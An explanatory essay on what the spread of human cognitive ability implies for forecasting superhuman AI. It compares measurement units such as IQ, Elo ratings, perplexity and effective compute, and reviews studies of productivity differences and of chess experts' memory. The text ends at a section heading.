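# What the Spread of Human Cognitive Ability Implies About Superhuman AI

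## The human range and the units that measure it

People differ a great deal in cognitive ability, although their brains are nearly alike. Most adults can follow a short proof with some help, but very few can find a new one. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) measure its progress against this spread. If the gap between a weak human performer and the best one is small, an AI system that has just caught up with the weak performer should overtake the best soon afterwards, but if the gap is large, AI may spend years or decades in between. People also use the spread to argue about how far beyond the best human a machine could go.

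The human range on a task is the span of performance from a weak human performer to the best one. Its size depends on who counts as weak, and even more on the unit. Forecasters have measured it in IQ points, chess ratings, test percentages and multiples of computing power. The same arithmetic is not valid in all of these units, and some of the disagreement about the range comes from people subtracting or dividing numbers when the result is meaningless.

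### Two pictures

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew the most famous picture of a narrow human range in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. The essay starts with a horizontal line that has the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other, which is how intelligence looks in everyday life. Yudkowsky then redraws the line with mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, the last two almost touching, and extends it to the right. He places those two so close together mostly because their brains have the same parts, including a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he attributes the remaining difference to minor genetic "engine tweaks". Something like a "Jupiter Brain", a hypothetical computer the size of a planet, belongs far to the right. Yudkowsky admits that this is generalising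 from fiction.

The essay also reports opposing views. Carl Shulman, another researcher on the future of AI, had noticed that some academics seem to picture a different line, with mouse, chimp, village idiot, average human, college professor, transhuman and Einstein evenly spaced. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's version at the 2006 Singularity Summit, he objected, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right," which left Yudkowsky speechless.

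*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run course of AI, is closer to Hofstadter's position. It argues that on most tasks, human performance extends down to the lowest possible level. Some people in comas fail at everything, and AI Impacts has the impression, without data, that other people fill the whole range between them and the world champions. To explain how people with nearly identical brains can differ so much, it compares them to runners, whose bodies share one design. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and about four times as fast over a mile.

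A large part of the problem is that neither line has a labeled axis. Yudkowsky writes of distance "in the space of brain designs", while Hofstadter was presumably thinking of what Einstein achieved. Two people with similar brain designs can differ greatly in what they achieve, so both pictures could be right. AI Impacts tries to resolve the ambiguity by separating performance from development effort, meaning how hard it is to build a machine that performs at a given level. Forecasters want to know the development effort, but neither anatomy nor a list of publications measures it directly, and AI Impacts declines to give it a formal unit.

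### Width, crossing time and headroom

The two pictures also conflate three questions. The first is width, or how large the human range is compared with the abilities below it, such as those of a chimp or a program that picks its moves at random. The second is crossing time, or how long AI takes to go from the bottom of the human range to the top on a given task. The third is headroom, or how much better than the best human it is possible to be.

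People move without noticing between claims about how wide the human range is, how long machines will take to cross it, and how much room there is above it. AI Impacts notes that those who think the range is narrow sometimes conclude that taking a machine from village idiot to Einstein needs little development effort, so progress around the human level will seem very fast. *How Smart Are Humans?* describes, and then questions, a common argument from width to headroom: humans are much smarter than animals, so the range of possible intelligence must be very wide; it would be surprising if humans happened to be at the top of it; therefore machines can probably get much smarter than humans. The comparison with animals establishes only that there is a lot of room below humans, so the conclusion about room above them depends on the claim about surprise.

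Draughts (checkers) shows that the time programs take to cross the human range, the room above it, and its width are separate questions. According to AI Impacts, a 1952 program could challenge a respectable amateur, and in 1994 the program Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player in history. Counting from the level of a respectable amateur, the crossing therefore took about forty years. In 2007 Chinook's makers solved the game, showing that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. A human who can already draw against anybody therefore has almost no room to improve, except at luring weaker opponents into mistakes. It would have been wrong to infer from the slow crossing that the scale extended far above the champions, or from the limited room above them that programs would cross the human range quickly. Neither the crossing time nor the final draw shows how far a respectable amateur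 stands above a player who moves at random.

The forty-year figure would also change with a different starting point. Starting from a child who has just learned the rules would make the crossing longer but leave the headroom unchanged. If the bottom were a patient in a coma, every human range would start at zero, and comparing it with the abilities of mice would be pointless. AI Impacts says it is more interested in where normal human performance falls, and it does not discuss headroom.

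### Ability, performance and value

Even with the question and the bottom of the scale settled, a scale could measure ability, performance or value. Ability is what a person or machine brings to a whole family of tasks, and nobody observes it directly. Performance is the result on a particular task on a particular occasion. Value is what that result is worth to other people.

A chess player who wins 64 per cent of games against an opponent, leaving out draws, has a modest edge, since the weaker player still wins more than one game in three. But if the two play 100-game matches, each for a single prize, the stronger player wins more than 99 matches in 100 and, over a career, nearly all the prize money. Anyone who judged their abilities by their winnings would greatly overestimate the gap between them.

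Inferring ability from performance is also risky. AI Impacts collects cases in which the best people in a profession produce many times more than the mediocre ones, but warns that it is unclear how much of the difference comes from general cognitive ability. Some of it could come from learning, non-cognitive skills, or several cognitive skills that are only weakly correlated. A tenfold difference in output is therefore compatible with either a small or a large difference in ability.

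### IQ reports a place in a ranking

IQ is the unit most people use, but it is close to the worst one available for this purpose. A test-taker's raw score is the number of items they answer correctly. To convert it into an IQ, the test's publisher gives the items to a large sample of people of the same age, ranks the results, and maps the ranks onto a bell curve, or normal distribution, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual unit of spread in a population, and on a bell curve about 68 per cent of people fall within one SD of the mean. Somebody who outscores 84 per cent of the sample gets an IQ of 115, whether they answered three more items correctly than average or thirty more.

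A normed score, such as an IQ, shows where a person stands in a population, not how much ability they have in absolute terms. If everyone became twice as good at reasoning, by whatever measure, and publishers renormed their tests, the average IQ would still be 100 and nobody's score would change.

| IQ | SDs above the mean | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
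| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 195 | 6.3 | 1 in 8 billion |
| 300 | 13.3 | 1 in 10^40 |

The higher the score, the more each additional IQ point increases rarity. Going from 115 to 130 makes a person seven times rarer, while going from 175 to 190 makes them nearly 300 times rarer.

About 8 billion people are alive, so the best of them would be about 6.3 SD above the mean, near IQ 195. That figure depends only on rank. It would be the same whether that person were slightly better than the runner-up or a thousand times better, so nobody can tell from IQ scores how wide the human range is. Real tests also don't measure anywhere near 195. A norming sample of 2,000 people contains, on average, one person above IQ 149, and scores much higher than that are extrapolations.

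Under the modern definition of IQ, a score of 300 would belong to one person in about 10^40, which is more than 10^30 times the number of people now living, so it corresponds to no position in any human population. IQ was originally mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100, so a four-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old scored 300. Test publishers abandoned that definition, partly because it makes no sense for adults. Under the modern one, "an AI with an IQ of 300" has no meaning until someone supplies a second scale that extends beyond the human range.

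Height has such a scale. American men average roughly 175 cm, with an SD of about 7 cm. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, reached 272 cm, nearly 14 SD above that mean, which is equivalent to an IQ a little above 300. If height followed a true bell curve, fewer than one man in 10^40 would be that tall. Wadlow grew so tall because he had a disorder of the pituitary gland, which can push people much further from the mean than the ordinary causes of variation do. Doctors could still measure his height because a centimetre is defined independently of how tall other people are. IQ has no such unit, so a forecaster who places an AI system a large number of SDs above the human mean first needs to find one.

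### Elo ratings and the item response curve

Chess ratings come closer to what is needed. The physicist Arpad Elo designed a system in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. For players A and B with ratings Ra and Rb, A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

with a win counting as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Two equal players each expect 0.5. The chess player with the 64 per cent edge stands 100 points above the opponent.

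If two players are 400 points apart, the exponent for the stronger player is −400/400 = −1, so E = 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91. The weaker player's expected score is 0.09, and the odds are 10 to 1 in the stronger player's favor.

A gap of 2,000 points is about what separates a beginner from the world champion, using AI Impacts' conservative figures of 800 and 2800. The exponent is −5, so the champion's expected score is E = 1/(1 + 0.00001) = 0.99999. The beginner can expect one point, meaning one win or two draws, from about 100,000 games. Nobody has tested this directly. The figure comes from chaining together many smaller gaps between players who do meet, and it is only as reliable as the formula is over so large a gap.

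People who design tests use nearly the same formula for questions. The item response curve links a test-taker's ability, θ, to the chance of solving an item of difficulty b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The constant a sets how sharply the item separates people slightly below its difficulty from people slightly above it. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. With a = 1, a test-taker whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty has a 73 per cent chance of solving it, and a test-taker three units above has a 95 per cent chance.

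This is Elo's formula in different clothes. Since 10 equals e^2.303, the chess version becomes

E = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00576(Ra − Rb)))

which is an item response curve where the opponent's rating is the difficulty and a is 0.00576 per rating point. A test question behaves like an opponent whose rating never changes. Mathematicians call this S-shaped function logistic.

Because of the S shape, a sudden jump in an AI system's score on one test is weak evidence of a sudden jump in its ability. Suppose a test has 100 equally hard questions, and a system's ability starts four units below their difficulty and rises by exactly one unit a year. Its expected scores in successive years are 2, 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98, a rise of 3 points in the first year and 23 in the fourth. If weak human test-takers score 27 per cent and the best score 73, the system appears to make little progress for three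 years and then crosses the whole human range in two. On a test with questions spread evenly from very easy to very hard, the same progress would appear as nearly a straight line.

### Order, differences, ratios

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified measurement scales by the arithmetic they allow. Some scales only rank things. On others, equal differences mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. A few also have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one thing has twice as much of the measured quantity as another.

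Ranks in the board game Go order players by skill. The numbers count down through the beginner grades, then up through the amateur and professional ones. AI Impacts notes that the top ratings seem to be closer together than the lower ones, so a gain of three ranks represents a different amount of improvement at different levels. IQ also orders people by ability. Differences in IQ reflect how rare scores are in a population, but the 15 points from 100 to 115 don't necessarily cover the same amount of ability as the 15 from 145 to 160.

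Differences in Elo ratings and item response abilities are meaningful. A 400-point Elo gap, for example, means odds of 10 to 1 anywhere on the scale. But neither scale has a true zero. Adding 1,000 to every chess rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so a champion rated 2800 can't be said to be three and a half times as good as a beginner rated 800. Even the differences depend on a convention, because stretching part of the ability scale and adjusting the curve that relates ability to the chance of a correct answer would fit the same answers just as well.

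Running speed is a ratio scale, so "twice as fast" means what it appears to mean. Odds are also a ratio scale, which complicates the two pictures of intelligence, because the same gap can look very different in different units. The distance from the beginner to the champion is 2,000 points if one subtracts ratings and a factor of 100,000 if one divides odds. On a graph, the ratings look like a steady slope and the odds look like a cliff, so people can choose whichever suits their argument.

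| Unit | What it supports | A statement that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Go rank | Order | "Three ranks is the same gain at any level" |
| IQ | Order, and rarity in a population | "IQ 150 is one and a half times IQ 100" |
| Elo rating, item response ability | Differences | "2800 is three and a half times 800" |
| Percentage of questions solved | Ratios of questions, but only order for ability | "From 40 to 80 per cent, it became twice as able" |
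| Running speed, computation | Ratios | "Twice the computation makes twice the mind" |

### Perplexity and effective compute

These distinctions have recently become practical. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) calls for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", and setting such limits requires a unit of measurement. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's candidate is perplexity, which it describes as its "closest approximation of model IQ".

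Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, averaged over a long text, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare their models, because most of what AI systems can do comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text.

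Unlike IQ, perplexity is an absolute measure. Every model in the world could halve its perplexity on a given text, whereas the average IQ never changes. Perplexity also has a fixed floor of 1, the score a perfect predictor would get on perfectly predictable text. But we can't place a perplexity of 8 above or below the human range until somebody has measured humans on the same text, and even then the comparison would cover only their ability to predict text. Nor does halving perplexity mean doubling intelligence. As Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, loss also does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Perplexity alone therefore can't specify a limit set relative to people, and OpenAI has not yet said where the first limit should be.

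Loss does give forecasters a way to quantify something like development effort. They can start with training computation, the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model, and adjust it for better algorithms, since a newer method can reach the same loss with fewer operations. The adjusted figure, called effective compute, is how much computation the old methods would have needed for the same result. If a developer uses ten times as many operations as before, and its new methods need only a third as many operations to reach a given loss, effective compute goes up by a factor of 10 × 3 = 30.

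Forecasters usually count such gains in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. A 30-fold gain is about 1.5 OOMs (log₁₀ 30 ≈ 1.48). OOMs add when the underlying factors multiply, so half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2, not 5. The adjustment for algorithms is substantial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Tenobrus, of the evaluation organisation METR, as saying that a very large component of the acceleration in AI research appears to be gains in compute efficiency rather than absolute compute.

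Effective compute is a ratio scale, but it is less well defined than metres or seconds. The factor for better algorithms depends on which old methods are the baseline and which result they must match. An improvement might cut the computation needed for predicting text by two thirds, but cut it by much more, or not at all, for writing programs. If the old methods could not have reached the result with any amount of computation, the factor is undefined.

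It is also a measure of what goes in. To use it for the human range, a forecaster has to find out how many OOMs separate a system at the bottom of the range from one at the top, and then how fast effective compute is growing:

crossing time = OOMs from bottom to top ÷ OOMs gained per year

If the two ends of the human range on some task were 3 OOMs apart, AI would take six years to cross it at half an OOM a year, but two years at one and a half OOMs a year. A crossing time from the early decades of computing therefore depends on both the task and how quickly computers and algorithms were improving then, and it can't be applied to another period without separating the two. AI Impacts similarly notes that its historical cases are less informative about the future if progress starts to come about in a very different way, such as through AI systems that rapidly improve themselves, though it expects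 the size of the human range relative to the space below it to remain informative.

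## How much people differ in what they produce

In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed a widely used IQ test for adults, tried to find out how far apart people are in everything that researchers had measured on large groups. Wechsler's book, *The Range of Human Capacities*, draws on about ninety studies, of traits as different as the height of American soldiers and the speed at which people sort cards. In each group he ignored the most extreme person at either end of every thousand, then divided the second-highest value by the second-lowest. On this method the bottom of the human range is the second-weakest person in a thousand. Stephenson's (1936) review of *The Range of Human Capacities* gives a sample of the results:

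| Trait | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

The ratios are small, though they tend to grow as the task gets more complex. Wechsler inferred that people differ less than they usually suppose. He thought that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a superior person, and that this slight difference leads to the vast gap in what the two achieve.

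Some of these ratios mean very little, because the unit has no true zero. On a modern IQ test, the second and 999th people in a thousand score about 143 and 57, which is about 2.9 SD above and below the mean. The ratio of their scores is 2.5. If the publisher had set the mean at 500 and the SD at 100, the same two people would score 790 and 210, and the ratio would be 3.8.

Stephenson, who admired the book, raised a related objection. About 400 students a year took an intelligence test to enter University College London. Counting from the bottom, the second and 999th places in a thousand corresponded to scores of 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. He thought the ratio could reach the hundreds with a wider range of candidates. But the test limited the time for each question, so the slowest candidates hardly ever finished one. If the limit is 30 seconds, a candidate who needs 25 seconds per question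 answers them all, while one who needs 35 answers none, even though the first is only 1.4 times as fast.

### Programmers who took 28 times as long

The most famous figure for differences in output is a by-product of *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968), which tested whether programmers debug faster at a terminal than when they hand in a program and wait two hours for the results. Twelve programmers, with an average of seven years' experience, each wrote and debugged two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations and one to find the way through a maze.

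The slowest programmer took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. The same twelve people differed by 16 to 1 in the time they spent writing that program, and by only 6 to 1 in its length. Sackman and colleagues worried mostly about the poor performers, warning that one could use up as much time or money as 5, 10 or 20 good ones. They wanted employers to find such people and weed them out.

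Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, reexamined the raw data. The 28 to 1 ratio mixes programmers who worked at a terminal with programmers who had to wait for their results, and the recorded hours include the waiting. Among programmers working under the same condition, the largest ratio is 14 to 1. Three of the twelve programmers wrote in assembly language, which spells out the processor's individual instructions, although the experimenters had recommended a higher-level language. Two of the three were the slowest of all, and leaving all three out lowers the ratio to 9.5 to 1. That is still close to the "10x programmer" of software folklore. *Origins of 10X*, published by the software consultancy Construx, defends the folklore partly by arguing that the 1968 data support it even after allowing for the flaws.

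But the ratio of slowest to fastest depends heavily on how many people take part, because a larger group is more likely to include someone unusually slow. To see how much this matters, suppose working times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. If the SD of the natural logarithm is 0.5, somebody one SD slower than the median takes e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as long.

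| Who is compared | Typical ratio of working times |
|---|---|
| Middle of the slower half and middle of the faster half | 2.0 |
| Middle of the slowest quarter and middle of the fastest quarter | 3.2 |
| Slowest and fastest of 12 people | 5 |
| Slowest and fastest of 100 people | 12 |
| Slowest and fastest of 1,000 people | 26 |

The population is the same in every row, and with a thousand participants it yields nearly the famous ratio.

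Prechelt recommended the first two comparisons and applied them to a much larger collection of 1,491 working times from 614 people on 61 tasks. The slower half typically took about twice as long as the faster half, and the slowest quarter took two to three times as long as the fastest quarter. The SD was about half the mean. These figures are close to those of the imaginary population. The gaps were wider for writing programs than for reading or maintaining them, but outside of writing, the slowest person rarely took more than 10 times as long as the fastest. Most of the participants were computer science students, whose training was more uniform than that of the professionals of the 1960s, and Prechelt thought that differences in ordinary workplaces might be larger. However, in DeMarco and Lister's 1984 field study of 166 professional developers, the slower half took 1.9 times as long as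 the faster half. Working time is also an incomplete measure, since many participants saved time by handing in worse work.

The long tail in these data is on the slow side, because a programmer can take almost any amount of time over a task but the time can't fall below zero. In a later dataset of Prechelt's, used in Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022), programmers who solved a task in Java took between 3.8 and 63 hours, a ratio of 17. The 75th percentile was 2.55 times the 25th, and the 90th was 3.7 times the median. These are percentiles of time, so a programmer at the 90th is slow and takes 3.7 times as long as the median programmer. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* reads them the wrong way round when it concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones. The median was between 7.25 hours (the 25th percentile) and 17 hours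 (63 ÷ 3.7), so the fastest programmer was between 1.9 and 4.5 times as fast as the median.

Some of the spread comes from people's own good and bad days. Slashdot's *Programmer Moneyball* summarises an article from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute which attributes much of the apparent gap between programmers to a few very poor performers and to day-to-day changes in each programmer's productivity. If half the variance in the imaginary population came from such daily changes, the SD of the stable differences between people would fall from 0.5 to 0.35, and the ratio between the slower and faster halves would fall from 2.0 to 1.6.

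It is also unclear which ability the stable part reflects. Sackman and colleagues found that scores on a written test of programming knowledge correlated with class grades in a separate group of nine trainees, but had no detectable relation to the experienced programmers' performance. The samples are so small that this is only weak evidence that general skill matters less once people specialise.

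### Complex jobs spread people out

Programming is a demanding job, and workers' output tends to vary less in simpler ones. In *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) grouped jobs by how much information workers must process. They expressed the SD of output as a percentage of the average worker's output, so that jobs with different products could be compared. The SD was about 19 per cent in low-complexity jobs, 32 per cent in medium-complexity jobs and 48 per cent in high-complexity jobs.

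A worker one SD above average therefore produces about 1.2 times the average in a simple job and 1.5 times in a complex one. The figure for complex jobs agrees well with Prechelt's data on programmers, and Wechsler's ratios also grew with complexity. Sales jobs had considerably larger spreads. One likely reason is that the slightly more persuasive of two sellers gets the whole order.

All these studies cover only people who were hired or admitted. The programming experiments, for example, left out people who could not program at all. AI Impacts notes that in its own examples, people skilled enough to be in a field are mostly above average already. The spread across the whole population would be wider, and for many complex jobs it would extend down to zero output.

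### Shockley's eight factors

The physicist William Shockley reported in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others in the same laboratory. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) describes a typical laboratory from this line of work, where more than a third of the staff published nothing over four years and a very small fraction wrote a major part of the papers.

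Luck alone could explain why a third of the scientists published nothing, so that figure is weaker evidence of inequality than it seems. If every scientist had the same chance of publishing, at an average of one paper in four years, 37 per cent would still publish nothing in any given four years. But only about one in 270 would publish five or more, so luck alone cannot explain how much the most prolific few wrote.

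Shockley's explanation was that a paper requires several different things to go right. A scientist has to

1. think of a good problem,
2. work on it effectively,
3. recognise a worthwhile result,
4. decide when to stop and write it up,
5. write adequately,
6. profit from criticism,
7. have the determination to submit the paper, and
8. persist in making the changes that the journal wants.

Someone who completely fails at one of these publishes nothing, however good they are at the rest. That is how a product behaves, and a sum does not, so Shockley multiplied:

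P = F₁ × F₂ × F₃ × … × F₈

P is the rate of publication, and each F is how well the scientist does at one of the eight factors. A scientist who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at every factor publishes 1.5⁸ ≈ 26 times as much. If the factors were added instead of multiplied, the same scientist would publish only 50 per cent more.

The model also predicts the shape of the distribution. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

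ln P = ln F₁ + ln F₂ + … + ln F₈

By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent contributions of similar size approximately follows a bell curve, even when the contributions do not. So ln P follows a bell curve, and P has a lopsided, lognormal distribution, which is roughly what Shockley found. If ln P has an SD of 1, scientists one SD above the median publish 2.7 times as much as the median scientist, those in the top 1 per cent publish at least ten times as much, and the top tenth write 39 per cent of all the papers.

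Anyone who wants to work backwards from output to ability has to know how many factors there are. If one ability enters k factors equally, and one person produces R times as much as another, their abilities differ by a factor of R^(1/k):

| Factors that the ability enters | Ability gap behind 10 times the output | Ability gap behind 100 times the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 10 |
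| 4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

If output is the product of eight factors, a hundredfold difference in publications requires less than a twofold difference in each factor, which is well below Wechsler's ratio for hard learning. Wechsler's small ratios in ability and Shockley's large ratios in output could therefore describe the same people.

The 26-fold example also depends on whether people who are good at one factor tend to be good at the others. Suppose the logarithm of each factor has an SD of 0.2, so that someone 50 per cent better than the typical scientist at a factor is about 2 SD above average on it. If a single ability determines all eight factors, about one scientist in 47 publishes at least 26 times as much as the typical one. If the eight are unrelated, strengths and weaknesses mostly cancel out, and only about one in 200 million does. Laboratories have far too few staff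 for anyone that rare to be likely among them, so for a spread as large as Shockley's, either the factors must be correlated or people must differ much more in each of them. Neither would have to come from intelligence, since one of the eight factors is determination to submit a paper, and a well-run research group could help its members with most of the others.

### How heavy is the tail?

In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) found that a power law fitted job performance better than a bell curve in 94 per cent of 198 samples, which included 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. Psychologists who study workplaces had previously assumed a bell curve. In a power law, each time the level of output doubles, the number of people who reach it falls by the same factor. The distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people produce far more than the rest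 and account for much of the total.

The shape of the tail has little effect on comparisons between ordinary workers but an enormous effect on comparisons at the top. Suppose a forecaster knows the output of the best person in a thousand and wants to estimate the output of the best person in a million.

| Shape of the distribution | Best in a million ÷ best in a thousand |
|---|---|
| Bell curve (SD 48 per cent of the mean) | 1.3 |
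| Exponential | 2 |
| Lognormal (SD of the logarithm 1) | 5 |
| Power law (each doubling leaves a quarter of the people) | 32 |

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that O'Boyle and Aguinis had chosen measures that are skewed whatever the underlying distribution of performance. O'Boyle and Aguinis scored researchers by the number of papers they had published in leading journals, so the sample left out people who had published none there. They scored entertainers by award nominations, which reflect only exceptional work. Beck and colleagues argued that a suitable measure should cover the full range of workers and of performance, combine many behaviors and give everyone the same opportunity to perform. When the data came closer to meeting these conditions, the distributions were closer to bell curves.

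Leaving most people out of the data can make a bell curve look like a power law. In a perfect bell curve, about 17 per cent of the people more than 3 SD above the mean are also above 3.5 SD, and 2 per cent are above 4 SD. A chart of only the people above 3 SD starts at its highest point and drops away to the right, with no hump, and it would fit a power law much better than a bell curve.

Their conditions can also make the differences between people look too small. Many workplace studies use supervisors' ratings, and on a scale from 1 to 5 no employee can score more than five times as high as another, however much they produce. Requiring equal opportunity also removes a real cause of large outputs, since a scientist with early successes gets more money and better collaborators. Excluding that advantage makes sense when studying ability, but it would distort a study of how much science one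 person can end up producing.

Aguinis later moved some way from the power law. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (2017), which he wrote with Joo and Bradley, compared several distributions on 229 samples, where the earlier work had tested only two. For 75 per cent of the samples, the most likely distribution had an exponential tail, in which the number of people falls by the same factor with each fixed increase in output, rather than with each doubling as in a power law. On that evidence, a few people do produce far more than most, but in most occupations the best in a million would produce closer to twice as much as the best in a thousand than thirty times as much.

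### A hundredfold difference in pay

AI companies pay their researchers as if the distribution of their output had a very heavy tail. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that annual pay ranges from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for the stars of the leading companies, a factor of 600. Even within those companies, the stars earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues.

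Epoch AI argues that such gaps would arise even if the stars were only slightly better than everybody else. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect. It occurs when one person's work can reach a very large market and a larger number of less able people are a poor substitute for one very able person. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, a margin of about 1 per cent, and took nearly all the attention. An actor at the 90th percentile of pay earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor. For truck drivers, who can each drive only one truck at a time, the ratio is only 1.4.

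Both conditions hold in AI research. A single model serves about a billion people, so an improvement to it reaches all of them. Hiring more researchers is a poor substitute for hiring better ones because companies have only enough computing power for a limited number of large experiments. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that can run ten experiments. A star researcher learns something from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers adds little if they all learn from the same two.

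Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, and one researcher's decisions make that computing 1 per cent more productive, which is worth $100 million a year. A researcher who could achieve 1.1 per cent would be worth $10 million a year more, so the company could rationally pay up to 200 postdoctoral salaries for the extra tenth of a percentage point.

The superstar effect makes pay exaggerate differences in output today, but in Shockley's laboratories in the 1950s, pay understated them. Shockley calculated that a scientist had to increase output by 30 to 50 per cent to get a 10 per cent raise. If that relationship held at all levels of output, a scientist who published ten times as much as a colleague would earn only about twice the salary.

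So we can't infer from a hundredfold difference in pay how much researchers differ in skill. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure the quality of researchers, and lists other things that the companies may be paying for, such as knowledge of a competitor's expensive experiments, the ability to manage a team, and any edge in what they regard as a race. The size of the difference in skill matters for forecasts of AI that does AI research. If the highest-paid researchers were a hundred times better than average, running copies of one of them might speed up research far more than running copies of an average researcher. If they were only twice as good, and market conditions explained the rest of the difference in pay, the gain would be much smaller.

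### Every measure at the same cut

Much of the disagreement between these studies arises because they compare different people. Wechsler's rule, which compares the second-best person in a thousand with the second-weakest, can make most of their results comparable. The ratios below for jobs and programmers are estimates that assume lognormal distributions, with the spreads that Hunter and colleagues reported for jobs and Prechelt reported for programmers.

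| Measure | Second-best ÷ second-weakest in a thousand |
|---|---|
| Pulse rate | 1.9 |
| Card sorting | 2.5 |
| Output in jobs of low complexity | 3 |
| Hard learning | 3.8 |
| Output in jobs of medium complexity | 6 |
| Output in jobs of high complexity | 14 |
| Speed in programming studies | 18 |

People's output in simple jobs varies about as much as their scores on Wechsler's mental tests, which is some reassurance that the method works. The width of the human range changes almost tenfold from the top of the table to the bottom, even without counting papers, prizes or pay.

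AI Impacts takes large multiples of this kind as a sign that the range from mediocre ability to genius is many times larger than the range below mediocre. That conclusion depends on whether the ranges are measured by subtraction or by division. Suppose the best scientist writes ten papers, a mediocre one writes one, and the worst writes none. By subtraction, the upper range is nine papers and the lower range is one. By division, the best scientist writes ten times as many papers as the mediocre one, who writes infinitely many times as many as the worst, so the lower range is larger. AI Impacts also cites one Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. Most of those who scored zero could probably solve problems that defeat nearly everyone outside mathematics, and on an easier exam the infinite ratio between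 the winner's score and theirs would disappear.

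## What prodigies, savants and trained experts show

When Wechsler measured the range of human capacities, he left out the most extreme person at either end of every thousand. Many of the best-known stories about human ability are about such people, like the child who beats adults at chess or the man who repeats hundreds of digits after hearing them once. Whether their records show the limits of the brain depends on how they achieved them, which psychologists understand best for memory.

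### Chess boards in five seconds

Most adults can hold only about seven unrelated items, such as digits, letters or words, in short-term memory. Chess masters seem to break this limit. For his 1946 thesis, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed masters positions with about 25 pieces for five seconds, and they put 23 or 24 back correctly. He found no comparable difference in how masters and weaker players think about their moves, and both groups considered about the same number.

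In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each saw a position for five seconds, then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. When the positions came from the middle of real games, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the same kinds of pieces at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on the real positions.

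Their explanation was that the master sees chunks. A chunk is a familiar pattern that takes up one place in short-term memory, however many parts it has. The Chessprogramming wiki gives the example of a castled king with its rook, a bishop and three pawns. A beginner has to remember six separate pieces, while even a mediocre player can remember them as one set. Someone with an ordinary short-term memory that holds five chunks can rebuild a 20-piece position if each chunk contains four pieces.

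Chase and Simon also filmed the players copying a position that stayed in view, to find out where one chunk ended and the next began. Players seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces they placed after a single glance at the original, so a longer pause in the memory test probably meant that the player was fetching a new chunk. In a further test, the master recognised four positions out of nine but recalled them hardly better than the rest (83 per cent against 79), so he was not simply remembering whole games.

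The study had only three players, although its results agreed with de Groot's. Later researchers found that masters do slightly better than weaker players on random boards too. The theory can explain this, because a master who knows about 50,000 chunks, the usual estimate, will find a few of them on a random board by chance. But the main result makes the human range hard to measure, because the gap between master and beginner was 4 to 1 on one set of boards and disappeared on the random boards.

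### From 7 digits to 80

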